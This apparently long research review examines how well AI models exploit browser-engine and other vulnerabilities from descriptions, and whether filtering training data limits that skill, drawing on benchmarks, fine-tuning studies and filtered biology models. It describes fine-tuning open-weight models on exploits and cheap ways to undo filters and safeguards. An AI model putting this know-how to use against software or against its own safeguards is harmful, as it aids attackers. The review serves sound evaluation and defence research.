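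3. Gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, by locating objects, forging them, and reading and writing chosen places (four).
4. Get out of the sandbox, by finding where the program's code and data are and by reading and writing anywhere in its memory (five).
5. Take over the program, by redirecting it to a chosen address and then running the attacker's own code (two).

V8's normal protections stay on throughout. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, for which each model gained at least one capability in each tier. Each result is the best of three runs of up to 300 turns. The last column counts only cases in which the model ran its own code.

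| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Memory control in sandbox | Out of sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
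| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the patch is usually enough to reach the first tier, but the models differ after that. Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Haiku 4.5 triggered some of the flaws but got no further. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 often gained control of memory inside the sandbox but never escaped it. GPT-5.5 escaped twice and redirected the program's execution in one of those cases. When Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own agent software, it also used that flaw to run its own code. Mythos Preview didn't stall at any one stage, and it usually ran its own code once it had escaped the sandbox.

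The weaker models' results depended heavily on the kind of flaw. They did best on flaws that make V8 confuse one type of data with another while running WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. The code involved in those flaws is fairly self-contained. Flaws in V8's optimising compiler require reasoning about several stages of compilation and their timing, and the publicly available models gained no control over memory from any of these compiler flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds.

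At least one of Mythos Preview's exploits was probably not a copy. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee had once privately discussed the plan it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information on that technique, but the model may still have learned the component techniques from public texts.

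The 300-turn limit allows every model the same number of steps, but models can do different amounts of reasoning in each step. An average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $30 with Opus 4.7. Prices per word also differ between models, so cost is only a rough guide to how much reasoning each one did.

### Kimi K3 and newer models

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not manage to run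 its own code by exploiting any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models did so with an average of 20.

The score is presumably ExploitBench's usual one, the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model gains. A model that runs its own code gets full marks for that vulnerability, which widens the score gap between models that finish and models that don't. The counts of zero and 20 are therefore easier to interpret than the percentages.

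Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, so refusals do not explain its result. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models. They call the results preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. In another of those tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern on the firm's hardest set of tasks, where the model made meaningful progress on vulnerability research but had no verified solves.

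Newer models have done much better on the same 41 vulnerabilities. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card*s for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Anthropic ran each model 410 times, and the table's averages come from the half of those runs in which Anthropic told the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

| Model | Average capabilities gained (of 16) | Runs in which the model ran its own code (of 410) |
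|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.61 | 222 |

Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives a score of 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes the figure to OpenAI. That places Sol between the stronger Claude models, Mythos 5 (78%) and Opus 5 (70%), and well above Sonnet 5 (31%).

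The descriptions and patches in the test stayed the same while the results improved, but the newest models may have read more about these flaws in training. The knowledge cutoff is May 2026 for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Mythos 5.1, and all 41 vulnerabilities were public by then. ExploitBench's randomised grading rejects an exploit that relies on a memorised address, but it could still accept one adapted from a published example.

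### Stopping too early

Lee and Brumley concluded that the weaker models were limited by their reasoning rather than by the number of turns allowed, because failed runs ended at many different points instead of clustering at the limit. But runs would also end before the limit if models gave up early. When Lee and Brumley encouraged models to continue, the number of flaws that GPT-5.5 used to gain control of memory inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to eight, and technical failures ended many more of its runs.

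*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested this more thoroughly with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Each could take up to 2,000 turns, but when left alone, both nearly always stopped long before that, declaring the job finished or further progress impossible. On the 21 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, neither model ever ran its own code.

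Kang and colleagues then made the models continue after stopping and managed their notes differently. In particular, when a model concluded that something was impossible, they had it record that conclusion as unproven, because runs with such conclusions in their notes had tended to achieve less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then ran its own code on two of the 21 vulnerabilities, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro did so on five. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on these 21 rose from 32.4% to 67.0%. The average DeepSeek-V4-Flash run cost less than $3.

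The models had the same training and the same information about the vulnerabilities in both conditions, so the original test understated their skill. Kimi K3's 32% may be too low for the same reason. UK AISI had warned that its estimates of how far open-weight models lag did not predict whether those models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At least two open-weight models have now started to repeat it when given enough turns and better notes.

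Mythos Preview still scored higher on the same 21 vulnerabilities, reaching 91.1% in 300 turns. The comparison is biased in its favor because Kang and colleagues chose vulnerabilities that it had already exploited, but the model also had far fewer turns.

### What equal information shows

The weaker models had every fact about the vulnerability that Mythos Preview had. In many cases those facts were enough for Mythos Preview to build a working exploit, so the other models could not have failed in those cases for lack of them. A developer who deleted the descriptions would therefore not be removing what makes Mythos Preview better at this task than GLM-5.1.

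These results don't show how much strong models depend on descriptions. ExploitGym allows testers to withhold the description or the triggering input, but the results above all use the same package, and every ExploitBench run included the patch. A strong model might do much worse without these materials, or it might find another flaw, as happened in many ExploitGym runs.

The conclusion applies only to text that explains what is wrong with the software and how to trigger it. A full walkthrough of the exploit would have given the weaker models some of the steps they could not work out, but a walkthrough is operational text, which the developer already plans to remove.

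### Where the skill might come from

The skill could come from exploits in the training data, general ability, or practice on security tasks during reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). Both benchmarks measure only the finished model, so they cannot separate these sources.

A model doesn't seem to need targeted security training to write exploits for a well-defended browser engine. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its ability to general improvements. Yet Opus 5 ran its own code in 99 of 410 runs, compared with two for Opus 4.8. It could still have learned the skill from its training data, since both the public web text and the synthetic data from other models could have included exploit work.

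The comparison with Mythos 5 makes general ability less convincing as a complete explanation. In a test that gives no description and requires a model to find a new flaw in fully patched software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80.0%, but Opus 5 took control of only four targets and Mythos 5 took control of 13. When the models started from known crashes in Firefox, Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. Two models can therefore be about equally good at finding flaws but differ considerably at exploiting them. Mythos 5 may have been trained on more security material, or it may have a general advantage that finding flaws is not hard enough to reveal.

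The Decoder suggests that missing security data could explain Kimi K3's low score. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack requests, so those outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little exploit development. If that is right, Kimi K3 comes close to testing what happens when a developer filters most examples of exploitation out of a capable general model's training data.

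But the accusation is unproven, and even if it is true, Moonshot could have trained the model on exploits from elsewhere. Kimi K3's score is also almost the same as Sonnet 5's 31%, so it isn't low enough to need a special explanation.

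## What models learn to do from descriptions in their training data

An advisory can also appear in a model's training data instead of its prompt. Filtering training data affects only this case, and experiments that put the description in the prompt don't test it. The best evidence comes from small experiments on harmless subjects such as geography and arithmetic. Models in these experiments learned to act on descriptions, but often weakly, and they did much better after training on worked examples of similar tasks.

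### How a model can use what it read in training

In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a document, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right word more likely. The model keeps only the adjusted weights, which also reflect millions of other documents, and not a copy of the text that it could consult later.

In "out-of-context reasoning", a model draws on facts from training that are not in its prompt. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) suggests two ways this could happen. The model may recall several facts and combine them while it answers, without writing out the steps. Or training may already have combined them, so the model only has to recall the conclusion.

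Current models can use the simpler method of writing out what they remember and reasoning from those notes, as they would from a supplied document. This should work well for Heartbleed, which many documents explain, and badly for obscure vulnerabilities. The models Zhao and colleagues tested could not recall the right flaw from a CVE number alone.

If a model recalls an advisory poorly, an attacker can paste the text into the prompt. It is harder to tell whether training on thousands of advisories makes a model better at attacking software that its training data doesn't describe.

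### Descriptions against demonstrations

A demonstration is an example of a behaviour, while a description only states what the behaviour is. Exploits and walkthroughs demonstrate attacks, and advisories and incident reports describe them. Meinke and Evans tested which has more influence on a model when the two conflict.

Researchers fine-tuned (trained further) Llama-2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, on conversations in which an assistant answered questions about broken objects but refused questions about injured body parts. The training data also included statements, in up to 200 phrasings, that the assistant does give advice about certain body parts, which none of the conversations mentioned. If the model learned only from demonstrations, it would refuse to discuss those body parts.

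The model nearly always refused. Without the statements, it typically had a 1% probability of starting its answer with "Sure" when the question was about a body part. The statements raised the log-odds of the described behaviour by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise from 1% to 3%, but a shift of 0.58 raises 1% to only about 1.8%, which is too small a change to matter in practice.

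In another experiment, models wrote short profiles of teachers from different countries. In one version, about 80% of the example teachers from European countries were men, but descriptions said that nearly all teachers in one European country, which was absent from the examples, were women. The descriptions raised the log-odds of a woman by 0.31 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 for the largest, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. Those shifts would raise a 20% chance to about 25% and 30%. For Llama-2 7B the shift was 1.46, which would raise it to about 52%. The effect weakened but mostly persisted when the descriptions avoided the words "male" and "female" or named only cities, which makes simple word association an unlikely explanation.

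These results are only partly relevant to filtering. The training data always contained demonstrations that contradicted the descriptions, but a model trained without exploits would have no demonstrations competing with the advisories. The task was also very easy, because the model only had to choose between two answers it could already give, while writing an exploit requires getting a long series of steps right.

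### Inferring what no document states

A filter may remove every document that explains a technique and still leave hints about it in hundreds of others. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *Connecting the Dots* with this problem in mind. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and a place called, for example, "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance gave the answer. The model then had to identify City 50337 with no distances in the prompt. On average it named the right city (Paris, in this example) 56% of the time.

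GPT-3.5 did much better after training on about 5,000 examples per city than when the researchers put up to 200 of those examples in the prompt and did not let it reason in writing. The comparison is hardly fair to prompting, which used far fewer examples, and a current model that can reason in writing could presumably work out a city's location from a few distances.

The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could then write correct definitions for most of the simplest ones, such as adding 14, but had trouble with functions that both multiply and add. It was also weak at combining two functions. When each training example came from one of two unnamed functions, the model usually failed to identify the pair, though it did better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both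 models.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. In the city task, GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris and only had to match the new name to it, but a filtered model that had never seen a particular exploitation technique would have to invent it. The function task is a little closer to invention, since the model could also learn functions with unusual constants, such as adding 883.

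Advisories might influence models more than other text does. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites findings that models absorb more from a source when other training data supports it. Official vulnerability records would tend to meet this condition, because patches and source code in the same training data usually agree with them.

### Learning a procedure from its source code

Exploits are procedures, so the most relevant experiments test whether a model can carry out a procedure it has only read about. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) wrote short Python functions, each a random mix of arithmetic, loops and conditions, and gave them invented names. They trained models on the source code of some functions without showing their output for any particular input. They then tested the models with word problems that gave a function's name and an input, but not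 its code.

Training on the source code alone barely helped. Models learned to use the code only after a preparatory stage that included the code of 100 other functions, with 30 worked examples for each. After this stage and further training on the code of the test functions, Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, answered correctly 37% of the time. It had scored zero before training, as expected for invented functions.

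The preparatory stage apparently taught the model how code in general relates to behaviour, and the model could then apply this to new code. After this stage, reading a function's source code helped about as much as 100 worked examples of that function. Models still did better when the code was in the prompt.

This is a problem for a filter that removes only operational text. A model trained without any exploits still trains on large amounts of ordinary code together with its results, which could act as the preparatory stage. The model might then learn more from descriptions of attacks than it would have without that preparation. It is uncertain whether practice with ordinary programs carries over to attacks, because the main experiment used the same kind of function for practice and testing. But Cook and colleagues also found some transfer between different kinds of program. They prepared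 GPT-4o with ordinary programming problems, then trained it on the source code of three newly invented ciphers. It could apply the ciphers, and it handled different settings more evenly than a model trained on an unbalanced set of examples.

Their work suggests two reasons why filtering pretraining data might not be enough:

- **The practice can come later.** When models read all the source code first and practised on some of the functions afterwards, they also improved on the functions they had not practised. Reinforcement learning worked much better for this than imitation of correct answers. Developers usually train models in this order, with general text first and rewarded tasks later, so rewarded practice on ordinary or defensive tasks might help a model use attack descriptions it had read earlier. But with familiar programming problems, reading the code first gave little benefit over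 the practice alone.
- **Separate stages may be unnecessary.** With everything in one mixture, as in ordinary pretraining, an 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well as with separate stages, provided that the same source code appeared often enough in varied contexts. Many documents repeat the details of a famous vulnerability in this way, but few do so for an obscure one.

Source code, though, specifies every step, while a CVE record describes a flaw in the software but not how to exploit it. Cook and colleagues also tested complete descriptions in plain English, such as a statement that a function doubles its input and returns the absolute value. Models learned less from these than from code, although the difference was smaller for larger models. The models also only had to produce the result of a short calculation, which is far easier than writing a program that takes control of a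 browser.

### Procedures learned in one form and used in another

Reconstructing an exploit from an incident report means turning a prose description into code. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) examined how well a procedure learned in one such form transfers to another. Their main task was to find the shortest time needed to finish a job, such as preparing a dish, when some steps can happen at once and others have to wait. They wrote these problems in plain English, as graphs (lists of steps and the links between them) and as Python code. Then they trained small models on one form and tested them on all three.

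Models generally became good at problems in the form they had trained on and did much worse on problems in other forms. This held for four training methods and three families of models with up to 8 billion parameters. One model trained only on graphs did not recognise the same problem in English and added up the times of all the steps.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on graphs and then on English solved 78.2% of the English problems, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on English alone and 43.1% after training in the reverse order. The order matters for exploit writing too, but the experiment doesn't show which order would help there, because it tested solving problems in English rather than writing code. Starting with code instead of graphs worsened results on this task, though it helped with mathematics.

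If the poor transfer applies to attacks, a model whose training data covers exploitation only in prose should struggle to write exploits. The experiment is only weak evidence about large models, though, because it used small models and brief extra training, whereas a large model is trained on both prose and code about the same subjects throughout pretraining.

Lin and colleagues also found that the structural similarity of the closest training problems predicted success on a new problem slightly better than the number of broadly similar training problems did. All the correlations were weak (below 0.3), but the pattern suggests that a few exploits that a filter misses could matter more than their number implies.

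### Training on security text

Several groups have trained models on large collections of security text. Of these, *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using only descriptions. It started from two Qwen3 models and a collection of CVE records, catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques, detection rules and defensive guidance. Another model rewrote this collection as paraphrases, textbook chapters, questions with answers, and explanations of severity scores. After training on this material and then on conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on security benchmarks rose by 13.1 percentage points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 8.6.

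The benchmarks covered security knowledge, threat intelligence and the detection of vulnerable code, so the results are good evidence that descriptive text helps defenders. None required the models to write an exploit. The collection also included some operational text (small tests that imitate attackers' techniques), and the Qwen3 models had probably been trained on exploits before the project began. Ovadia and colleagues found that their models were a better starting point for later specialised training. If that also holds for attack tasks, descriptive text could make a model easier to turn into an attacker's tool, even if the model can't write exploits at first.

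Larger collections are even less suitable for separating explanations of attacks from the attacks themselves. *RedSage* (2026) describes a model trained on about 11.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages. The pages were selected for their relevance to security, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of text.

Other projects convert descriptions into demonstrations before training. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used writeups, which are contestants' accounts of how they solved problems in capture-the-flag competitions. In these competitions, contestants break into specially prepared programs to find a hidden string. The project turned the writeups into simulated records of an agent working through each problem, without needing the original programs. Models trained on these records did about as well as leading proprietary models. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities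 with CTF-Dojo* (2025) instead took hints from 8,361 writeups to help agents attack real copies of the competition programs, then kept the successful attempts as training data.

Many writeups give the attack step by step, so a strict filter would count them as operational text. But someone with a capable model could still use this method to turn prose about attacks into demonstrations and fine-tune an open-weight model on them, whatever its developer had removed from the training data.

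### The Cisco fine-tuning study

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in the Cisco study *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on more than 4,500 pairs. Each pair matched information about a vulnerability with an exploit and a short summary. The exploits came from Exploit-DB, and another model, Kimi K2.5, had cleaned them up and added the reasoning that leads to them.

The study's headline result is an improvement of over 42.5% in exploit quality. GPT-5.2 scored quality out of 26 by comparing each exploit with one written by a person, and nobody ran the exploits. The improvement applies only to the 46 test vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code remotely. The score fell on the other 22, which let an attacker read or write files outside the permitted folder (path traversal).

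| Criterion | Maximum | Remote code execution | Path traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets the right flaw in the right way | 5 | 0.77 → 1.03 | 2.06 → 1.46 |
| Reproducible | 5 | 1.04 → 1.76 | 2.16 → 2.10 |
| Avoids damage and side effects | 4 | 1.93 → 2.80 | 3.49 → 2.64 |
| Checks whether the attack worked | 4 | 1.31 → 1.47 | 2.68 → 1.89 |
| Clear logic | 3 | 0.90 → 1.18 | 1.98 → 1.48 |
| Guards against unintended use | 2 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
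| Quality of implementation | 2 | 0.37 → 0.64 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.55 |
| Total | 26 | 6.58 → 9.38 | 13.53 → 10.18 |

The path traversal scores after training add up to 10.86 rather than 10.18, so at least one published figure is wrong, but the total fell either way. The average score across all 68 vulnerabilities rose by roughly 10%.

Most of the gain on remote code execution had little to do with finding a way to attack the software. Avoiding damage contributed 0.87 points of the 2.80-point gain. Targeting the right flaw contributed 0.26, and its score remained at about a fifth of the maximum. The model may mainly have learned what a tidy proof of concept looks like. It may also have produced a complete program more often, since the judge gave zero on every criterion but one when the exploit was missing. Gezgin and colleagues found that many exploits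 that seem to work never reach the vulnerable code, and a judge that reads the program without running it could easily miss this.

Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal depends more on memorised patterns and remote code execution more on multi-step reasoning. They also mention that badly configured training runs could have the opposite effect, improving path traversal and harming remote code execution. The study is weak evidence about how fine-tuning affects exploit skill in general, because it has few test cases and its results are sensitive to the training settings.

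The researchers also varied the information in the prompt for 17 existing models. There were six levels:

1. The CVE description.
2. The description and the CVE number.
3. The same plus metadata from the US National Vulnerability Database, such as the type of weakness, severity and affected products.
4. The description, number and GitHub security advisory, without the metadata.
5. The description, number, metadata and advisory.
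6. All of these plus related material from GitHub.

More information generally helped. Chen and colleagues report a substantial gain between levels 2 and 3 and little further improvement at levels 4 to 6. They do not report an important gain from adding the CVE number at level 2. But Zhao and colleagues, who ran the PoCs, found that source code still helped a great deal when models already had the description and patch. The judge may have been unable to recognise this kind of improvement, or the GitHub material may have contained less useful code. The results by level also show how existing models responded to prompts, not what models learn from training. The fine-tuned model was trained only on level 5, so the comparison does not show which kind of description is best to train on.

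The main limitation for the question of filtering is that every training example paired a description with an exploit, so the study measures what a model learns from the two together. A developer who filtered out operational text would remove the exploits, which are what the model learned to write.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of descriptive security text on exploit writing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Isolating the effect of descriptions, however, would require removing only the attacks and keeping the descriptions of them.

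Testing whether models can learn to reconstruct working exploits from descriptions of attacks would require two models with the same design and the same general training data, including ordinary code. One would also train on advisories, incident reports and explanations of attacks, and the other on an equal amount of unrelated text. Neither would see exploits or step-by-step attack instructions at any stage, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A third model, trained on the descriptions plus exploits and attack instructions, would show whether a model of that size could reconstruct exploits at all.

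In the closed-book test, each model would get vulnerable software but no description of the flaw. The first model would have read about these vulnerabilities in training, so any advantage it had over the others would show how much it could recall and use.

The open-book test is more important, because an attacker can usually look up the description. Both models would get the descriptions of vulnerabilities published after their training, along with the source code and a chance to run their attempts. The possible results have very different implications:

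- **Only the model trained on descriptions writes working exploits.** Descriptive text then teaches a skill that carries over to new vulnerabilities, and a filter that keeps it leaves much of the danger in place.
- **Both models write them equally well.** General programming ability is then enough, and removing descriptions from the training data would weaken defenders without stopping attackers.
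- **Neither model writes them, but the third does.** Operational text is then the scarce ingredient, and the developer can keep the advisories.

A gap between the first two models could also arise because the model without security training does not understand the terms in an advisory. If so, a glossary in the prompt should close much of the gap. Testers would also need to run the exploits and record how far each attempt got, as Lee and Brumley did for V8.

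Cost is probably the main reason nobody has done this. Many models with unrestricted training data still write almost no exploits for well-defended software, so two small models would probably both fail, and comparing them would reveal nothing. Small models would have a more realistic chance with simple web vulnerabilities, but the results might not apply to browsers or operating systems.

A version that needs less compute could borrow the method of Cook and colleagues. Researchers could invent a small programming system with its own kinds of flaws, fine-tune an existing model on prose about those flaws, and test whether it can exploit new examples of them. They would not have to train a model from scratch, because an existing one could not have seen exploits for an invented system. But the model would still have general exploitation skill from its original training, so the experiment would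 show only what the descriptions added to that skill.

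## Filtered biology and medicine models when the missing text is supplied

Researchers have trained models on filtered data and tested them in detail, but most of the filters removed text about biology or medicine rather than hacking. The models are small by current standards, and nobody asked them to write an exploit. The tests are still the best public evidence on whether a model can make up for missing training data, either by reading the missing text in its prompt or by inferring it from related text that the filter kept.

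### A two-stage filter for biology

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, and UK AISI trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the filtered models to lack certain facts about viruses and laboratory methods. These facts are fairly harmless in themselves, but experts use them as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

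The first stage of the filter is a list of 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. The word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a mixed test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates how likely each flagged document is to be hazardous, so that harmless ones can be returned to the training data.

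About 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training contained two or more of the terms. The strictest version of the filter removed them all without using the classifier. In the final phase, which used more scientific text, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and the word list and classifier together removed 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models with four-option questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they did not show the model the options together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either test. The last column is the average score on four tests of general ability.

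| Main phase | Final phase | Multiple choice | Without options | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

On questions without answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, their lead over guessing was between a third and a half smaller than the unfiltered model's, and some of the remaining lead may come from skill at eliminating bad options. General ability hardly changed. However, the unfiltered model did not know much hazardous biology either, so the filter had little to remove.

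### The cost of putting the knowledge back

The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, the longest run tried. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid some of the other safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

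Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result less favourably, as a measure of how much training it takes to restore what the filter removed. They estimate that one such training run costs about $50 in computing time. On either interpretation, computing power isn't a serious obstacle for an attacker who has the model's weights.

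Data may be a bigger obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the papers and test questions behind WMDP cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and that a collection of truly dangerous biology information would be harder to obtain. This argument is much weaker for computer security because exploits are public. The Cisco researchers could take thousands of them from Exploit-DB.

### Open-book questions

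*Deep Ignorance* tested what happens when an attacker supplies the missing text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions for the test, each based on the abstract of a paper about hazardous biology. In the open-book version, the model being tested also saw that abstract, which contained the answer.

The filtered models did well on the open-book questions, as did the unfiltered one. So the filtered models could still understand text about facts they hadn't learned in training, and a filtered model with a search tool could look up much of what it was missing.

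It is less clear how much understanding this required. The researchers describe the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but their instructions to Claude asked for challenging questions that need deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If the questions were in fact trivial, the test mostly measured whether a model can find a sentence in a paragraph. A CVE record does not contain the exploit the way an abstract contains the answer to such a question. The result is good evidence that a filtered model can use a supplied fact, but not that it can build something the text leaves out.

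The researchers also tried adding a safeguard called Circuit-Breaking after training, which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text while leaving its processing of harmless text unchanged. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. They were also harder to attack with example questions and answers in the prompt. Filtering alone was relatively weak against such attacks. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, no model resisted, whatever its safeguards.

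Circuit-Breaking might therefore help a developer who keeps the weights private, since outsiders could not fine-tune the safeguard away. In security, however, a model that cannot use text about a vulnerability could not help an administrator who pastes in an advisory and asks what to do. The safeguard would have to distinguish explaining a flaw from exploiting it, and the biology experiments did not test distinctions that fine.

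*Deep Ignorance* mentions that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which is one reason not to worry too much about such tools. That is reasonable when the danger lies in a fact, but not for exploits, because many people who can find an advisory could not write the exploit.

### Filtering single passages

If a textbook has one dangerous page, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that page or discard the entire book. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They removed medicine and tried to preserve biology, as a harmless substitute for removing a dangerous subject while preserving a useful related one.

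Only about 23% of the training documents contained no medical tokens. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. Document filtering therefore removed about as much non-medical text as medical text, and it left many medical passages in the other documents.

Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering tokens. In masking, medical tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also skips that training, and replaces each medical token in the context with a neutral placeholder. To choose the tokens, they trained a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of a word, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software.

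The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the model with tokens removed, and about a thirtieth of that used to train the model with whole documents removed. Both gaps grew with model size.

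The factor of 7,000 is less dramatic than it sounds, since a model trained without medical words will naturally predict them badly. But the token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Filtering made the models slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects. When Rathi and Radford filtered different amounts of text, token filtering consistently reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same drop in medicine.

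Token filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. Bringing the 1.8-billion-parameter models back to the unfiltered level took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after a leading "unlearning" method, which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. It took three times as much after masking and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

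Rathi and Radford did not run an open-book test, and the biology result may not apply to their models. The biology filter kept documents with a single listed term, so the biology models were probably trained on much of the vocabulary. A model that was never trained on a subject's vocabulary might struggle with a passage about that subject. If so, token removal could be a better defence against supplied text than document filtering, but a worse choice for anyone who wants the model to read advisories.

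Rathi and Radford also found that a simple classifier could tell medical text from other text almost as well from the filtered models' internal activations as from the unfiltered model's, but it was clearly worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. They think the models mainly distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, and the model with tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. A security analyst needs finer distinctions, such as which kind of attack a log entry shows, and this is a good reason to keep descriptive text in the training data.

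### What neighbouring text can replace

A developer who keeps advisories assumes the model will not work out the missing part from related material. This assumption seems to hold for small models in medicine. The token-filtered models kept nearly all their biology knowledge but could not answer medical exam questions.

Maiwald and colleagues give the most detailed evidence, from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed the proteins of all viruses, or of narrower groups, from the training data. When they removed only some viral families, the loss in performance was largely limited to those families, and training on the proteins of other viruses did little to make up for it. They also measured how much better the largest models predicted the effects of mutations than the smallest ones did. The filtered models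 made 99% of the unfiltered models' gains on non-viral proteins, but only 36% on viral ones.

Related data did help, however. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins in one set of tests and 33% in another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so it stayed ahead. A language model trained without exploits could similarly benefit from later training on ordinary programming, although proteins are only loosely comparable to code.

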